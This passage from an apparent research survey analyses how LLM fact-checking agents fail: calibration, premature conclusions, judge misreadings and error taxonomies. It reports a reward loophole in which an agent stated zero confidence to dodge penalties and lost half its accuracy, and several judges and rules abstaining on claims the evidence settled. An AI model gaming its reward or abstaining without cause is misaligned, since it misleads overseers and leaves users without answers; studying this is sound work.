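Yang (2026), in *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation*, found by contrast that web search slightly improved calibration. When GPT-5.4 checked 95 claims, its calibration error was 0.022 from memory and 0.010 with search. It got only three claims wrong from memory and two with search, so the set was too easy to show much about confidence in wrong verdicts. The evidence that searching causes overconfidence therefore comes mainly from small models.

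### Which errors carry the most confidence?

To find out which kinds of mistake a system makes confidently, researchers need a confidence score for every verdict and a diagnosis of every error. Dixit and Pandey had both for R2VC, a fixed pipeline that doesn't choose its own searches. R2VC retrieves 24 passages from Wikipedia and generates 16 candidate verdicts, each from a random selection of up to 16 passages. A separate model scores each candidate against the evidence. A small statistical model then uses that score, the agreement between candidates and several other features to estimate the probability that a candidate is right. If the probability is below 60%, or the evidence score is too low, R2VC returns "uncertain".

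Dixit and Pandey drew their 250 errors from across the range of confidence, so that low-confidence verdicts wouldn't dominate, and from across evidence scores, correct labels and datasets. They gave each error a main category, such as retrieval failure, and a subtype, such as a page about the wrong entity. Other main categories covered insufficient or ambiguous evidence, misuse of good evidence, poor citations, a wrong choice between candidates, and a badly set threshold for abstaining.

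Retrieval failures, which mostly involved the wrong entity, had the highest confidence, while errors from insufficient or ambiguous evidence had the lowest. This fits how R2VC estimates confidence. A page about the wrong Veldra can match the claim closely and lead all the candidates to agree, which raises the estimate. When the evidence is insufficient, it matches the claim poorly and the estimate drops.

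Abstaining when confidence is low therefore catches many cases of thin evidence but few wrong-entity errors. These errors also span more than one of Gong and colleagues' classes, because the evidence can't settle the claim and yet the system is very sure of its verdict.

Excessive caution was also common. Most of the 250 errors were "uncertain" verdicts on claims that the benchmark labels as supported or refuted. R2VC less often mistook supported claims for refuted ones or the reverse. Because Dixit and Pandey deliberately spread the sample, these proportions may not hold for R2VC's errors in general.

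They also tested R2VC without its confidence model. On FEVER, the calibration error rose from 0.0125 to 0.0312, the Brier score rose from 0.083 to 0.161, and accuracy fell from 84.7% to 77.5%. Better confidence estimates can raise accuracy here because the benchmark scores "uncertain" as "not enough information" (NEI), so abstaining at the right time turns some wrong verdicts into right ones.

The Brier score improves whenever a system makes fewer errors, so part of the change comes from accuracy rather than confidence. A system that always stated its average accuracy as its confidence would score 0.130 at the higher accuracy and 0.174 at the lower one. The full version of R2VC beats this baseline by 0.047, and the version without the confidence model beats it by only 0.013, so the confidence model does help separate right verdicts from wrong ones. A supplementary table in the same paper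 gives the full version's Brier score as 0.10, which would reduce the advantage but not remove it.

### True conclusions that the agent has not earned

A benchmark that compares verdicts with labels can't detect a premature conclusion that happens to be true. Khosravi and Huo built SUFFICE to detect such conclusions. Its 938 tasks are based on public records of software vulnerabilities, clinical trials, drug recalls and company filings. In each task, an agent checks a record and may report one of three conclusions of increasing strength. The benchmark specifies which combinations of checks justify each one. For example, an agent might accept a vulnerability report that has a description and a link to a published advisory.

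SUFFICE scores each report against two standards. A conclusion is false if the source record doesn't support it, and premature if the checks that the agent actually ran don't establish it. On 480 tasks, the results as percentages of all tasks were:

| Agent | False conclusions | Premature conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 13.0 | 56.9 |
| Agent that sees the requirements and its own results | 26.7 | 28.3 |
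| HESP | 0.0 | 11.7 |
| PRIME | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The checks in these tasks always return correct values, so every false conclusion must also be premature. The basic agent therefore reached a true conclusion that it hadn't established on 43.9% of the tasks, compared with only 1.6% for the agent that could see the requirements. The basic agent looks better on truth alone because it reached half as many false conclusions, but it is much worse when judged by whether it had done the work. It also reported a conclusion on only 59% of the tasks where one was justified, compared with 99% for the other agent.

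HESP, which Khosravi and Huo adapted from a system for triaging security alerts, never reported a false conclusion. It scored 59.2 out of 100, the highest score possible on these tasks. Its score fell to 49.0 when Khosravi and Huo credited only conclusions that the recorded checks established.

PRIME's zeros follow from its design, since it reports only what its recorded checks justify, but it can't detect errors in the record. In another test of 240 tasks, where a language model judged some of the evidence by reading text, PRIME reported false conclusions on 4.6% of the tasks. The agent in the Veldra example was in the same situation when it misread the years. Requiring a second judgment that agreed with the first reduced false conclusions to 0.8%, but added about 1.2 model calls per task and led to slightly fewer justified conclusions.

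The distinction also applies to fact-checkers, though they rarely have such precise rules for what counts as enough evidence. By this standard, every answer FIRE gives from memory is premature, even if it is accurate.

### Finding a better signal than stated confidence

One remedy for premature stopping is to replace the model's own judgment of its confidence. Wang, Khalid and colleagues (2026) do this in *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* by taking two measurements before any search.

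Certainty is measured from the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, normally as the difference between the total for words meaning "true" and the total for words meaning "false". Consistency is measured by having the model write one set of explanations assuming the claim is true and another assuming it is false. A separate model then estimates how strongly the two sets contradict each other. If the model has learned that Canberra is the capital of Australia, both sets of explanations should give Canberra as the capital, even when the claim names Sydney.

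The system answers directly when certainty and consistency are both high. If certainty is high but consistency is low, it treats this as possible overconfidence and searches for evidence on the points where the explanations differ. On these claims, the targeted search gave an average F1 of 0.66 on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, compared with 0.58 for a longer general search. On FELM-WK, the scores were 0.67 and 0.55.

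Combining the measurements also gave better-calibrated confidence than asking the model for it. With GPT-4o-mini on HOVER, the calibration error fell from 0.39 to 0.21, which is still large. When Wang and colleagues replaced FIRE's confidence signal with their own and kept its search module, average F1 improved on all three datasets they tried. With GPT-4o, their complete system reached an F1 of 0.76 on HOVER's false claims, compared with 0.66 for FIRE. With GPT-4o-mini, however, it did slightly worse than FIRE on SciFact's false claims.

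The certainty formula could itself create overconfidence, because it sets certainty to its maximum of 1 if the two most probable words both mean "true". Suppose the model gives "True" a probability of 30%, "true" 28%, "False" 27% and "false" 15%. The totals are 58% for true and 42% for false, so the model is nearly undecided, but the formula still gives a certainty of 1.

### Rewarding honest confidence

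Developers can also train an agent to state its confidence more accurately. Ordinary training for search agents rewards correct answers and ignores confidence, so claiming to be certain never lowers an agent's reward. Xuan and colleagues tried subtracting a penalty based on the Brier score from the reward. If the agent states confidence $q$, the reward is $1-(1-q)^2$ for a right answer and $-q^2$ for a wrong one.

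This reward is zero for both right and wrong answers when the agent reports zero confidence, so the agent can avoid the penalty without trying to be right. On Natural Questions, the 3-billion-parameter model's calibration error fell from 0.528 to 0.091, but its accuracy also fell, from 43.1% to 22.3%.

Xuan and colleagues closed the loophole by scoring every right answer at least 1, with a bonus for confidence, and every wrong answer at most 0, with a penalty for confidence. Accuracy then rose slightly to 45.5%, and the calibration error was 0.303. On HotpotQA, the calibration error fell from 0.699 to 0.286. Calibration also improved when the agents used live web search, which they had not used in training. The largest model had 7 billion parameters and the questions had short answers, so it is uncertain how well the method would work for a large fact-checking agent.

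### Letting the agent abstain

Yang gave GPT-5.4 web search, scholarly search and a tool for running code, and allowed it to answer "uncertain". It abstained on 6 of the 95 claims and gave 87 right verdicts and 2 wrong ones on the rest, an accuracy of 97.8%. The version with ordinary web search and no abstention gave 93 right verdicts and also 2 wrong ones. Abstaining therefore reduced coverage without reducing errors, although the two versions had different tools.

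The abstaining agent also had a worse Brier score than ordinary search, 0.0385 compared with 0.0213, but most of that difference comes from how abstentions are scored. Yang treats each abstention as a 50% probability, which adds 0.25 to the sum of squared errors. The six abstentions account for 0.0158 of the agent's score. Abstention could also prevent very few errors on this set, because the model makes only two or three mistakes on it.

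## Errors made with the evidence in hand

An agent can find the passage that settles a claim and still give the wrong verdict. The judge may misread the passage or demand stronger proof than the annotators did, and some systems discard a correct verdict in a later check. Another search does not correct these judgement errors. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), a study of language models that grade answers to questions, separates them from insufficient evidence. It labels a wrong verdict a "judge reasoning error" when the retrieved text contains the relevant evidence.

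Gong and colleagues do not define any of their three classes as errors made with the evidence in hand. Pavlíček and colleagues measured how common these errors are by tracing the reference evidence from the source to the verdict.

### Small stores and full collections

The experiment used 100 claims from FEVER, 93 from FEVER 2.0 and 100 from AVeriTeC, and checked each claim against both a full collection and a small store. The full collections contain 20.8 million Wikipedia passages and 55 million passages from archived web pages. The small stores contain only text that annotators had recorded as evidence. The FEVER store has 46 passages, the FEVER 2.0 store has 52, and each AVeriTeC claim has its own store of the annotators' questions and answers. Almost any search of a small store finds the evidence, so most of the remaining errors must come from later steps.

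For Wikipedia, both sources contain the same annotated sentences, and the full collection only adds other text around them. The AVeriTeC comparison is less controlled because its small stores contain answers that annotators wrote, which can state a fact-checker's conclusion outright, while the full collections contain the text of the web pages. The test for complete evidence is also weaker with the full collections, because it requires only one passage from each cited page, which may be the wrong one.

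One small model, Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters, made all the search decisions and verdicts in the main comparison. Pavlíček and colleagues used all 293 claims while developing the system, so its accuracy on new claims could differ.

### Where the errors arose

The simplest procedure searches once, using the claim as the query. With the small stores, it got 78 of the 293 claims wrong. Sixteen of these were Wikipedia claims labelled NEI, which have no reference evidence to follow. For the claims that do have reference evidence, Pavlíček and colleagues recorded the first point at which any of it was missing:

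| Wrong verdicts on claims with reference evidence | Small stores | Full collections |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence not in the source | 0 | 37 |
| In the source, but the search missed it | 0 | 28 |
| Found, but not passed to the judge | 2 | 3 |
| System malfunction | 4 | 2 |
| Complete evidence reached the judge | 56 | 20 |
| Total | 62 | 90 |

Judgement errors make up 90% of all errors with the small stores and 22% with the full collections. The judge had about half as many chances to make this kind of error with the full collections, because complete evidence reached it for only 115 claims, compared with 226 from the small stores. The smaller share therefore doesn't mean that it read evidence better. It gave a wrong verdict on 25% of the 226 claims and 17% of the 115.

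Most of that difference comes from the mix of datasets. Only six of the 115 claims are from AVeriTeC, where the judge did worst with the small stores, so at least 14 of the 20 judgement errors are on Wikipedia claims. For Wikipedia claims alone, the judge was wrong on 18% of those with complete evidence from the small stores and 13% to 18% of those with complete evidence from the full collection.

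All 37 errors with evidence missing from the source are on AVeriTeC claims, and the missing page may not have caused every one. The system was right on 23 of the 60 claims whose archives lack a cited page. It also made more errors with the full collections on the 39 claims whose cited pages were all in the archive, getting 13 right compared with 26 with the small stores. The table records only the first gap, so if a cited page is missing and the judge misreads another page with the same fact, the error counts as missing evidence rather than as a judgement error.

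### How a right answer becomes a wrong verdict

The judge's reply is a form with several fields. It contains a verdict, a short explanation, an estimate of how much of the claim the evidence covers, and an assessment of whether each passage supports or refutes the claim. If the verdict is supported or refuted, a program checks it against four rules:

- **Stance:** the judge must have marked at least one passage as agreeing with the verdict, with a confidence of 0.6 or more.
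- **Coverage:** for a supported verdict, the judge must report that the evidence covers the whole claim.
- **Conflict:** if the judge marked passages on both sides, the verdict must be "conflicting evidence", and that verdict requires passages on both sides.
- **Attribution:** if the claim contains a reporting word such as "said" or "declared", a second model call checks whether the evidence establishes who said what and when.

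A verdict that breaks a rule becomes NEI. The program can't change the verdict from supported to refuted, even when the rest of the form clearly indicates that the claim is refuted.

The Labor Day claim, which the retrieved passage contradicts, shows the consequence. These are the relevant parts of the judge's reply:

| Part of the reply | Content |
|---|---|
| Verdict | Supported |
| Assessment of the passage | Refutes the claim |
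| Explanation | Concludes that the claim is refuted |
| Verdict after the stance rule | NEI |

The stance rule correctly flagged a contradiction, since no passage agreed with the verdict. But the judge had already reached the right answer in its passage assessment, and the program could have taken the verdict from there. Pavlíček and colleagues found five claims with this contradiction and complete evidence, and this change would have corrected all five verdicts.

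The judge's prompt in Pavlíček and colleagues' study on fixed evidence asks for the verdict before the explanation, which may contribute to the problem. The model therefore enters "supported" or "refuted" before it writes out any reasoning, and it may reach a different conclusion a few lines later. The researchers did not test a version with the explanation first.

### Abstentions by the judge and by the rules

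With the small stores, the system answered NEI on 34 claims labelled supported or refuted. The judge had the complete evidence for 33 of them. The judge itself abstained on 15 of those 33, and on the other 18 it gave a different verdict, which a rule changed to NEI.

| Origin of the wrong NEI verdict | Claims |
|---|---|
| **A rule changed the verdict** | **18** |
| The attribution check rejected it | 8 |
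| It contradicted the judge's own explanation | 5 |
| No passage had a matching assessment | 3 |
| The judge reported a conflict without clear passages on both sides | 2 |
| **The judge abstained** | **15** |
| It did not draw a conclusion from an incompatible fact | 5 |
| It did not accept a satirical or fabricated origin as refutation | 4 |
| It did not take a step of arithmetic or evaluation | 4 |
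| It did not resolve an unusual paraphrase | 2 |

The split between 18 and 15 comes directly from the saved replies. The finer categories are less certain, because Claude, Anthropic's language model, proposed them after the run and no independent reader validated them.

Only ten of the 18 changed verdicts were right before the rules changed them, so switching the rules off would have corrected ten of the 33 errors. Taking the verdict from the passage assessments would have corrected the five contradictory verdicts. The remaining three verdicts were wrong before the rules applied.

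The rules also corrected some verdicts. Of the 24 they changed across all 293 claims, five went from wrong to a correct NEI, ten went from correct to wrong, and nine were wrong both before and after. On the Wikipedia claims, the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. On AVeriTeC, the number of correct verdicts fell from 71 to 65, one fewer than the system would have got by always answering "refuted".

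Most of the harm came from the attribution rule, which blocked ten verdicts, seven of them correct. Certain words trigger the rule, even in claims that don't report anyone's statement. The claim "35% of revenue goes to states", about Nigeria, triggered it because the program treated "states" as a verb. Another claim said that officials had declared the first coronavirus case in a Wisconsin county by a certain date. The judge correctly refuted it using a passage that reported no confirmed cases on that date, but the word "declared" triggered the rule, which blocked the verdict. In the final results, errors like these look the same as those of an overcautious judge.

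### Is the judge wrong or only strict?

Some of the judge's abstentions are defensible. One FEVER claim describes *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* as a horror film, while the evidence lists it as science fiction. FEVER labels the claim "refuted", but the judge answered "not enough information" (NEI) because a science-fiction film can also be a horror film. FEVER's guidelines apply the same reasoning to the claim "Shakira is Canadian".

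In other abstentions, the judge and the annotators differed on what counts as proof. For four AVeriTeC claims, the evidence showed that the story came from a satirical or fabricated source. The annotators counted this as refutation, but the judge abstained on the grounds that the passages did not show whether the event had happened. The prompt encourages this reasoning because it allows "refuted" only when a passage directly contradicts part of the claim.

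A larger model can follow its prompt more strictly than a smaller one and score worse. One claim in Pavlíček and colleagues' study on fixed evidence was that two named men had received eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence reported the sentences but did not name the men. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen model treated the missing names as a minor gap and answered "supported", which matches the label. The 27-billion-parameter version answered NEI, which seems to follow the prompt's demand for evidence of the whole claim. Such strictness helps explain why the larger model was right on 156 of the study's 300 claims and the smaller one on 186. A prompt that stated which inferences are acceptable might narrow the difference, but the researchers did not test one.

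They also tried two ways of using more computation on the same evidence. The first was to ask the smaller model five times, with the passages in a different order each time, and take the majority verdict. This raised correct verdicts from 186 to 196. The second was a "Tribunal", in which two roles quote evidence for or against the claim, an auditor assesses each quotation without knowing which side it was meant to help, and a program then derives the verdict. The Tribunal was right on only 164 claims because it abstained on almost half of all claims. Using its verdict where it reached one and the judge's verdict elsewhere gave 195 correct verdicts, at a similar cost to the vote.

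All six versions of the Tribunal abstained on the claim that tourism makes up 24% of Kenya's GDP, although the evidence contained three figures between 8.2% and 10.9% and three of the four single judges refuted the claim. In the version that used the larger Qwen model throughout, the auditor agreed that the figures refuted it. But a rule required the claim itself to state the period of any numerical comparison, and this claim gave no date.

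### Ten judges on the same passages

To test whether these errors were specific to one model, Pavlíček and colleagues gave ten models the same passages from the small stores for all 293 claims. The first three numeric columns show percentage accuracy. The next two cover the 215 claims labelled supported or refuted, and the last shows how many correct verdicts the rules added or removed overall.

| Judge | FEVER | FEVER 2.0 | AVeriTeC | Ended as NEI | Of these, changed by a rule | Net effect of rules |
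|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 80.0 | 74.2 | 72.0 | 17 | 10 | +4 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 83.0 | 78.5 | 68.0 | 37 | 10 | −4 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 84.0 | 74.2 | 66.0 | 28 | 8 | −3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 80.0 | 79.6 | 60.0 | 50 | 7 | −6 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 80.0 | 62.4 | 64.0 | 44 | 9 | −7 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B | 72.0 | 60.2 | 53.0 | 82 | 3 | 0 |
| Phi-4 14B | 80.0 | 64.5 | 56.0 | 60 | 5 | +3 |
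| gpt-oss 20B | 85.0 | 78.5 | 60.0 | 43 | 4 | −2 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 81.0 | 72.0 | 54.0 | 75 | 21 | −15 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 82.0 | 73.1 | 48.0 | 40 | 8 | −5 |

Every judge abstained on some claims that had a definite label. Rules caused only 85 of the 476 wrong NEI verdicts in this test, partly because it used an earlier prompt without the attribution check. The smallest Qwen model abstained least, but it had an advantage because Pavlíček and colleagues had developed the prompts with it.

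The abstentions were concentrated on certain claims. At least seven judges ended with NEI on each of 26 claims, while none did on 76 others. The 26 may be hard to judge, have doubtful labels, or lack sufficient evidence. Pavlíček and colleagues did not trace the reference evidence in this test, so the test can't distinguish between these explanations or show how many of the abstentions were judgement errors.

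The effect of the rules depended on how each model filled in the form. Muse Glimmer often answered "supported" while reporting incomplete coverage, and the coverage rule alone changed 15 of its verdicts. The Labor Day contradiction was more widespread. In 27 cases across eight of the ten judges, the verdict was the opposite of every passage assessment the judge was confident in. Those assessments matched the label in 19 of these cases.

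A second judge from another developer may not catch the first one's mistakes. Pavlíček and colleagues found in their study on fixed evidence that the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model and Gemma 4 were both wrong on 124 of the 300 claims, and gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them.

### Stronger models also pick a side

Larger and newer models make judgement errors too, especially when the evidence conflicts. The difficulty isn't new. When Schlichtkrull and colleagues gave their 2023 baseline the annotators' own evidence, it scored 0.74 out of 1 on refuted claims and 0.15 on conflicting ones. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, gave four recent models the annotated evidence for AVeriTeC claims and allowed them to answer that it conflicted. The clear-cut claims in this table have the label supported or refuted:

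| Judge | Clear-cut claims judged correctly | Conflicting claims judged supported or refuted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 80% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87% | 30% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 79% | 48% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 68% | 21% |

The prompt included three worked examples and an instruction not to reduce conflicting evidence to one side. With a neutral prompt, the models gave one-sided verdicts on 59% to 64% of the claims with conflicting evidence. Xu disabled or minimised the models' reasoning modes where possible, so the models may do better in ordinary use.

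The models often recognised the conflict when asked directly. In a fresh conversation, Xu gave each model the same evidence and asked whether it contained evidence both for and against the claim. GPT-5.6 Terra answered yes on 29 of the 44 conflicting claims that it had judged one-sidedly, and Claude Sonnet 5 on 28 of 45. On clear-cut claims that they had judged correctly, they answered yes only 8% and 12% of the time, respectively. The other two models failed a validity check for this test. A model that can identify a conflict when asked may still have overlooked it while reaching its verdict, but missing evidence can't explain the error.

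Xu's reply format puts the reasoning before the verdict, unlike the format in the Labor Day case. In 279 replies, gpt-oss-120b assigned its chosen verdict a probability of at least 99.99% by the time it wrote the verdict. Asking for reasoning first may therefore prevent a verdict from contradicting the explanation, but the explanation can still favour one side.

Some of these errors depend on debatable labels. One claim is that face masks cause hypoxia, a lack of oxygen. The evidence refutes this for healthy people but qualifies it for patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. Three older models, voting as a panel, answered "refuted", which counted as an error although many readers would accept it. Xu planned an independent review of the conflict labels but did not complete it.

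### More searching did not recover the lost accuracy

If the judge already has the evidence, a more elaborate search can't add much. Pavlíček and colleagues compared the single search with four procedures that can search again. The gate prompts the model to judge whether the passages are sufficient and, if not, to identify what is missing. The ledger lists up to three questions in advance and follows up on those still open. The dependency controller uses the answer to one question in the next query, as the Acme claim requires. The tool agent chooses its own searches and decides which passages to read and pass on.

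The cells on the right show accuracy in per cent, first with the small stores and then with the full collections:

| Procedure | Model calls per claim | FEVER | FEVER 2.0 | AVeriTeC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single search | 1.0 to 1.1 | 81.0 → 62.0 | 74.2 → 57.0 | 65.0 → 36.0 |
| Gate | 2.1 to 2.7 | 81.0 → 65.0 | 68.8 → 55.9 | 65.0 → 34.0 |
| Ledger | 4.4 to 4.6 | 81.0 → 63.0 | 69.9 → 57.0 | 64.0 → 37.0 |
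| Dependency controller | 7.9 to 9.8 | 67.0 (small only) | 51.6 (small only) | 45.0 (small only) |
| Tool agent | 4.3 to 10.9 | 80.0 → 66.0 | 66.7 → 51.6 | 65.0 → 42.0 |

With the small stores, the adaptive procedures made two to nine times as many model calls without a consistent gain. A single search found complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that have any, so there was almost nothing left to find. The dependency controller did much worse, partly because the small model often failed to produce the structured replies the controller needs. Those runs counted as failures even though the judge still gave a verdict. A larger model might plan more reliably.

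The full collections left more evidence for further searches to find. The single search had not found all the evidence needed for 19 Wikipedia claims, but the gate and the ledger found complete evidence for at most three more claims than the single search in either dataset. Their accuracy stayed within three points of the single search's accuracy.

The tool agent searched much longer in the full collections than in the small stores, reaching its step limit in 103 of 293 runs compared with 11. It scored 4 points higher than the single search on FEVER and 6 points higher on AVeriTeC, but about 5 points lower on FEVER 2.0. With about a hundred claims per dataset, these differences could easily be due to chance.

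Pavlíček and colleagues therefore tested the agent on 714 Wikipedia claims that they had not used before. It was right on 54.2%, compared with 55.7% for the single search, and the 95% interval for the difference ran from −5.2 to +2.1 points. The published figures imply that the agent got 23 more NEI claims right than the single search did, and 34 fewer of the others. It also passed complete evidence to the judge for fewer claims, so it may have done better on NEI claims because it gave the judge less evidence.

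### The same request can produce a different verdict

Small differences between these procedures are hard to interpret because the judge sometimes gave different verdicts on identical requests. With the small stores, switching from the single search to the gate or the ledger changed whether the verdict was right in 22 cases in total. In 21 of these, the judge received the same request as in the single search, so the extra searching can't have caused the change.

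Pavlíček and colleagues measured this variation by running the single search twice. With the small stores, all 293 requests to the judge were identical, yet 20 verdicts changed. With the full collections, 292 requests were identical and 32 verdicts changed, but the number of correct verdicts rose only from 151 to 152, because 11 wrong verdicts became right and 10 right ones became wrong.

The researchers had set the model to always choose its most probable output, which should make its replies repeatable. They suspect that text stored in the server's memory from earlier requests affected the results, but they did not isolate the cause. The server had also been reloading the model about a hundred times an hour because the search and judge calls used different settings.

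They then repeated the comparison on the full collections without these reloads. The gate and the single search sent the judge identical requests for 248 claims, and only one of these changed between right and wrong. The gate now showed a small gain of 1.0 point on FEVER, 4.3 on FEVER 2.0 and 1.0 on AVeriTeC. It corrected seven verdicts and spoiled one. If the gate made no difference, so that each of the eight changes was equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur with probability

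$$2 \times \frac{1 + 8}{2^8} \approx 0.07.$$

The gate may therefore help a little, but it takes more than twice as many model calls and recovered only a small part of the 17 to 29 points that the single search lost with the full collections. The ledger and the tool agent still showed no clear gain.

### What the three classes would call these errors

Gong and colleagues' rules would label many of these errors by what happened in the search, even when the search had succeeded. Suppose the gate retrieves the Labor Day passage, correctly judges it sufficient and stops. The judge then contradicts itself, and the stance rule changes the verdict to NEI. Because the system retrieved nothing after its initial evidence, the rules would classify this as an overconfidence error, even though the final verdict is an abstention.

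The same fault gets a different name if the system searches for longer:

| What happens | Class under the rules | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The system stops with sufficient evidence, and the judge abstains | Overconfidence | The judge demanded too much proof |
| The system stops with sufficient evidence, and a rule changes a correct verdict | Overconfidence | The rule was faulty |
| The agent has the evidence but still expands its graph and searches the web, and the judge then misreads the evidence | Insufficient evidence | The judge misread the evidence |
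| The agent finds the evidence, searches until its limit and leaves the key passage out | Exhausted budget | The agent chose the wrong passages |
| The judge's reply breaks the required format | None | The system malfunctioned |

The judge had received the complete reference evidence in all 33 cases with a wrong NEI verdict. Someone who looked only at the final verdicts could wrongly conclude that evidence was missing.

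WKGFC can't answer NEI, so its judgement errors appear as wrong "supported" or "refuted" verdicts. Some of its roughly 70 overconfidence errors on FEVER may be misreadings of a graph that already contained the answer. To count these, Gong and colleagues would have to compare each initial graph with the reference evidence, which their three rules don't require.

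## How an error classification is built and checked

Researchers can classify failed runs by reading and grouping them, by applying programmed rules to the trajectories, or by having a language model label them. Rules like those of Gong and colleagues give repeatable results but can miss the cause of an error. People and language models can look for the cause but may disagree about it.

### What each method needs and can miss

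| Method | What it needs | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| People read the runs | Written definitions and readers who know the subject | Hours of reading | Rare faults that aren't in the sample |
| A program applies rules | Complete logs and, for some rules, reference evidence | Writing and testing the rules | Causes that leave no trace in the log |
| A language model labels the runs | A prompt with definitions, and human labels to check against | Computing, plus the human check | Subtle errors in long runs |

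In *SearchAuditor*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that search the web to answer difficult questions. Failed runs are slow to read: they averaged 73 messages and 65,100 tokens each, which would take a person around three hours. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) adds that labels for the decisive step are often costly and ambiguous, because choosing that step can require expert knowledge.

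A language model is much faster, but someone has to check its labels. Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues (2026), in *Take It All*, had GPT-4o-mini rate which texts and images helped or confused their fact-checking system. Their error analysis doesn't compare these ratings with human ones. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), researchers checked errors that language models had marked in 216 text samples and judged only 49.5% of the markings correct. The models often found a real problem but gave it the wrong category, for example calling a contradictory statement incoherent. Human annotators were no better on one task, where the researchers judged 45.3% of a small sample of their markings correct.

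The methods can also be combined. For *A Generative-AI-Driven Claim Retrieval System Capable of Detecting and Retrieving Claims* (2025), one author read 140 wrong predictions, 20 from each of seven models, and found that in 16% of them an earlier step had failed to find the relevant fact-checks. The researchers then measured automatically how often this happened, which let them count the error in far more cases than one person could read.

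### Nine types of failure in FIRE

Xie and colleagues examined FIRE's failures to find out whether most came from inadequate evidence or from poor reasoning about good evidence. They sorted 135 failed claims into nine types under four issues. FIRE with GPT-4o-mini made about 133 errors on the same three datasets, judging by the published recall figures, so the 135 are probably all of that version's failures.

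The last column of this table, which is not from *FIRE*, gives the nearest of Gong and colleagues' three classes:

| Issue | Type of failure | Claims | Nearest class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset (44) | Not a claim, such as the bare name "Elvis Presley" | 13 | None |
| | Unclear or subjective, such as "there is no record of how many sons he had" | 20 | None |
| | Benchmark label probably wrong | 11 | None |
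| Knowledge (50) | Claim requires expert knowledge, for example of astronomy | 4 | None |
| | Model remembers a fact wrongly | 16 | Overconfidence, if it didn't search |
| | Evidence is missing, incomplete or wrong | 30 | Insufficient evidence or overconfidence |
| Reasoning (26) | Model overlooks part of the claim or invents a part | 18 | None |
| | Model is too strict, as with the "FUN Word-Cross Puzzle" | 8 | None |
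| Debatable (15) | Sources disagree, as on whether Japanese immigrants brought fortune cookies to San Francisco | 15 | None |

Only 46 of the 135 failures (34%) are of a type that corresponds, even roughly, to one of the three classes. The other 89 come from the dataset, the model's reasoning, a need for expert knowledge or a debatable subject. The trajectory rules could still put many of these in a class. If FIRE judges "Elvis Presley" from memory, this would count as an overconfidence error, although no search could show that a name is true or false. None of the nine types corresponds to an exhausted budget, because Xie and colleagues classified failures by cause, not by how the run ended.

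Problems with evidence make up 22% of failures and reasoning errors 19%, so neither of the explanations Xie and colleagues set out to compare accounts for most of them. The evidence category also groups together failures that need different fixes. In some runs the model had no outside evidence and reasoned badly on its own, in others the evidence covered only part of a long claim, and in others the evidence was false. Xie and colleagues suggest splitting long claims into pieces with one to three facts each, which would help with partial coverage but not with false evidence.

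Some types are hard to tell apart. The strict reasoning type includes cases where the model kept to the evidence and would have been right if it had added common sense. Another reader could say that the evidence in those cases was incomplete. Xie and colleagues gave each failure one type, but their analysis contains no rule for such cases and no measure of agreement between readers.

Deciding whether the model or the benchmark is at fault can be just as hard. In *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025), annotators agreed on only 52.4% of the fact-checking examples that an automatic filter had flagged as possibly ambiguous or mislabelled. The filter selected difficult cases, so agreement on ordinary failures could be higher.

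### SearchAuditor's six causes

Liang and colleagues also developed their classes from observed failures. In a pilot they used many narrow labels, but some became catch-alls and others overlapped. They merged these into six classes, wrote rules for the boundaries, and went back to the runs to relabel them:

| Class | What the agent does wrong | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate mismanagement | Compares possible answers badly, for example by settling on one too soon | 27.2% |
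| Search coverage gap | Never looks for the decisive evidence | 22.8% |
| Constraint neglect | Accepts an answer that conflicts with a condition in the question | 19.1% |
| Unverified source reliance | Trusts a source without checking it, for example from a snippet | 16.5% |
| Entity-relation misbinding | Attaches a fact to the wrong person, date or relation | 11.3% |
| Unsupported answer | Guesses, and no other class explains the failure | 3.0% |

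In the Veldra example, an agent that never looks for the town hall's opening year has a search coverage gap, while one that mistakes the renovation year for the opening year has made an entity-relation misbinding error.

Each failure gets one class and one critical step, the earliest decision that establishes the failure and whose correction would make the right answer reachable again. When a search result is misleading, annotators mark the query if it was faulty, and otherwise the first step that misused the result. They also mark neighbouring steps that are equally defensible choices, which gives an average span of 4.3 messages.

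The class shares cover only some failures. Liang and colleagues started with 3,500 runs and excluded 212 that ended without an answer they could grade, because a tool failed or the agent ran out of context or turns. Another 1,674 runs were graded wrong, and annotators kept 1,243 of these. They dropped runs if the benchmark question was faulty, the grader had marked a right answer wrong, the log was incomplete, the search tool could not supply the evidence, or the run had several equally important errors. This collection would therefore exclude many of FIRE's 44 dataset problems and any run that hit its limit without answering.

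Claude Opus 4.6 suggested where the error in each run was and which class it belonged to, and a single annotator then labelled the run. The annotators could reject these suggestions, but the suggestions may still have influenced them, and agreement can't be measured with only one annotator per run. The labels can be partly checked against the text the agent retrieved. In 12.4% of the runs labelled as search coverage gaps, that text contained the correct answer word for word. These labels aren't necessarily wrong, since a page can contain the right name without connecting it to the question, but they would be good cases for a second annotator to review.

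### How well models find the critical step

Liang and colleagues gave language models the question, the wrong answer and the complete run, but not the right answer or any search tool. The models had to identify the critical step and the class. These are the percentages they got right:

| Model and method | Exact step | Step within the span | Class | Class and span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, one reading | 38.3 | 51.9 | 52.0 | 32.9 |
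| GPT-5.5, SearchAuditor | 44.9 | 58.7 | 54.8 | 38.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, SearchAuditor | 39.9 | 54.8 | 50.7 | 33.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, SearchAuditor | 36.1 | 48.4 | 44.2 | 30.6 |

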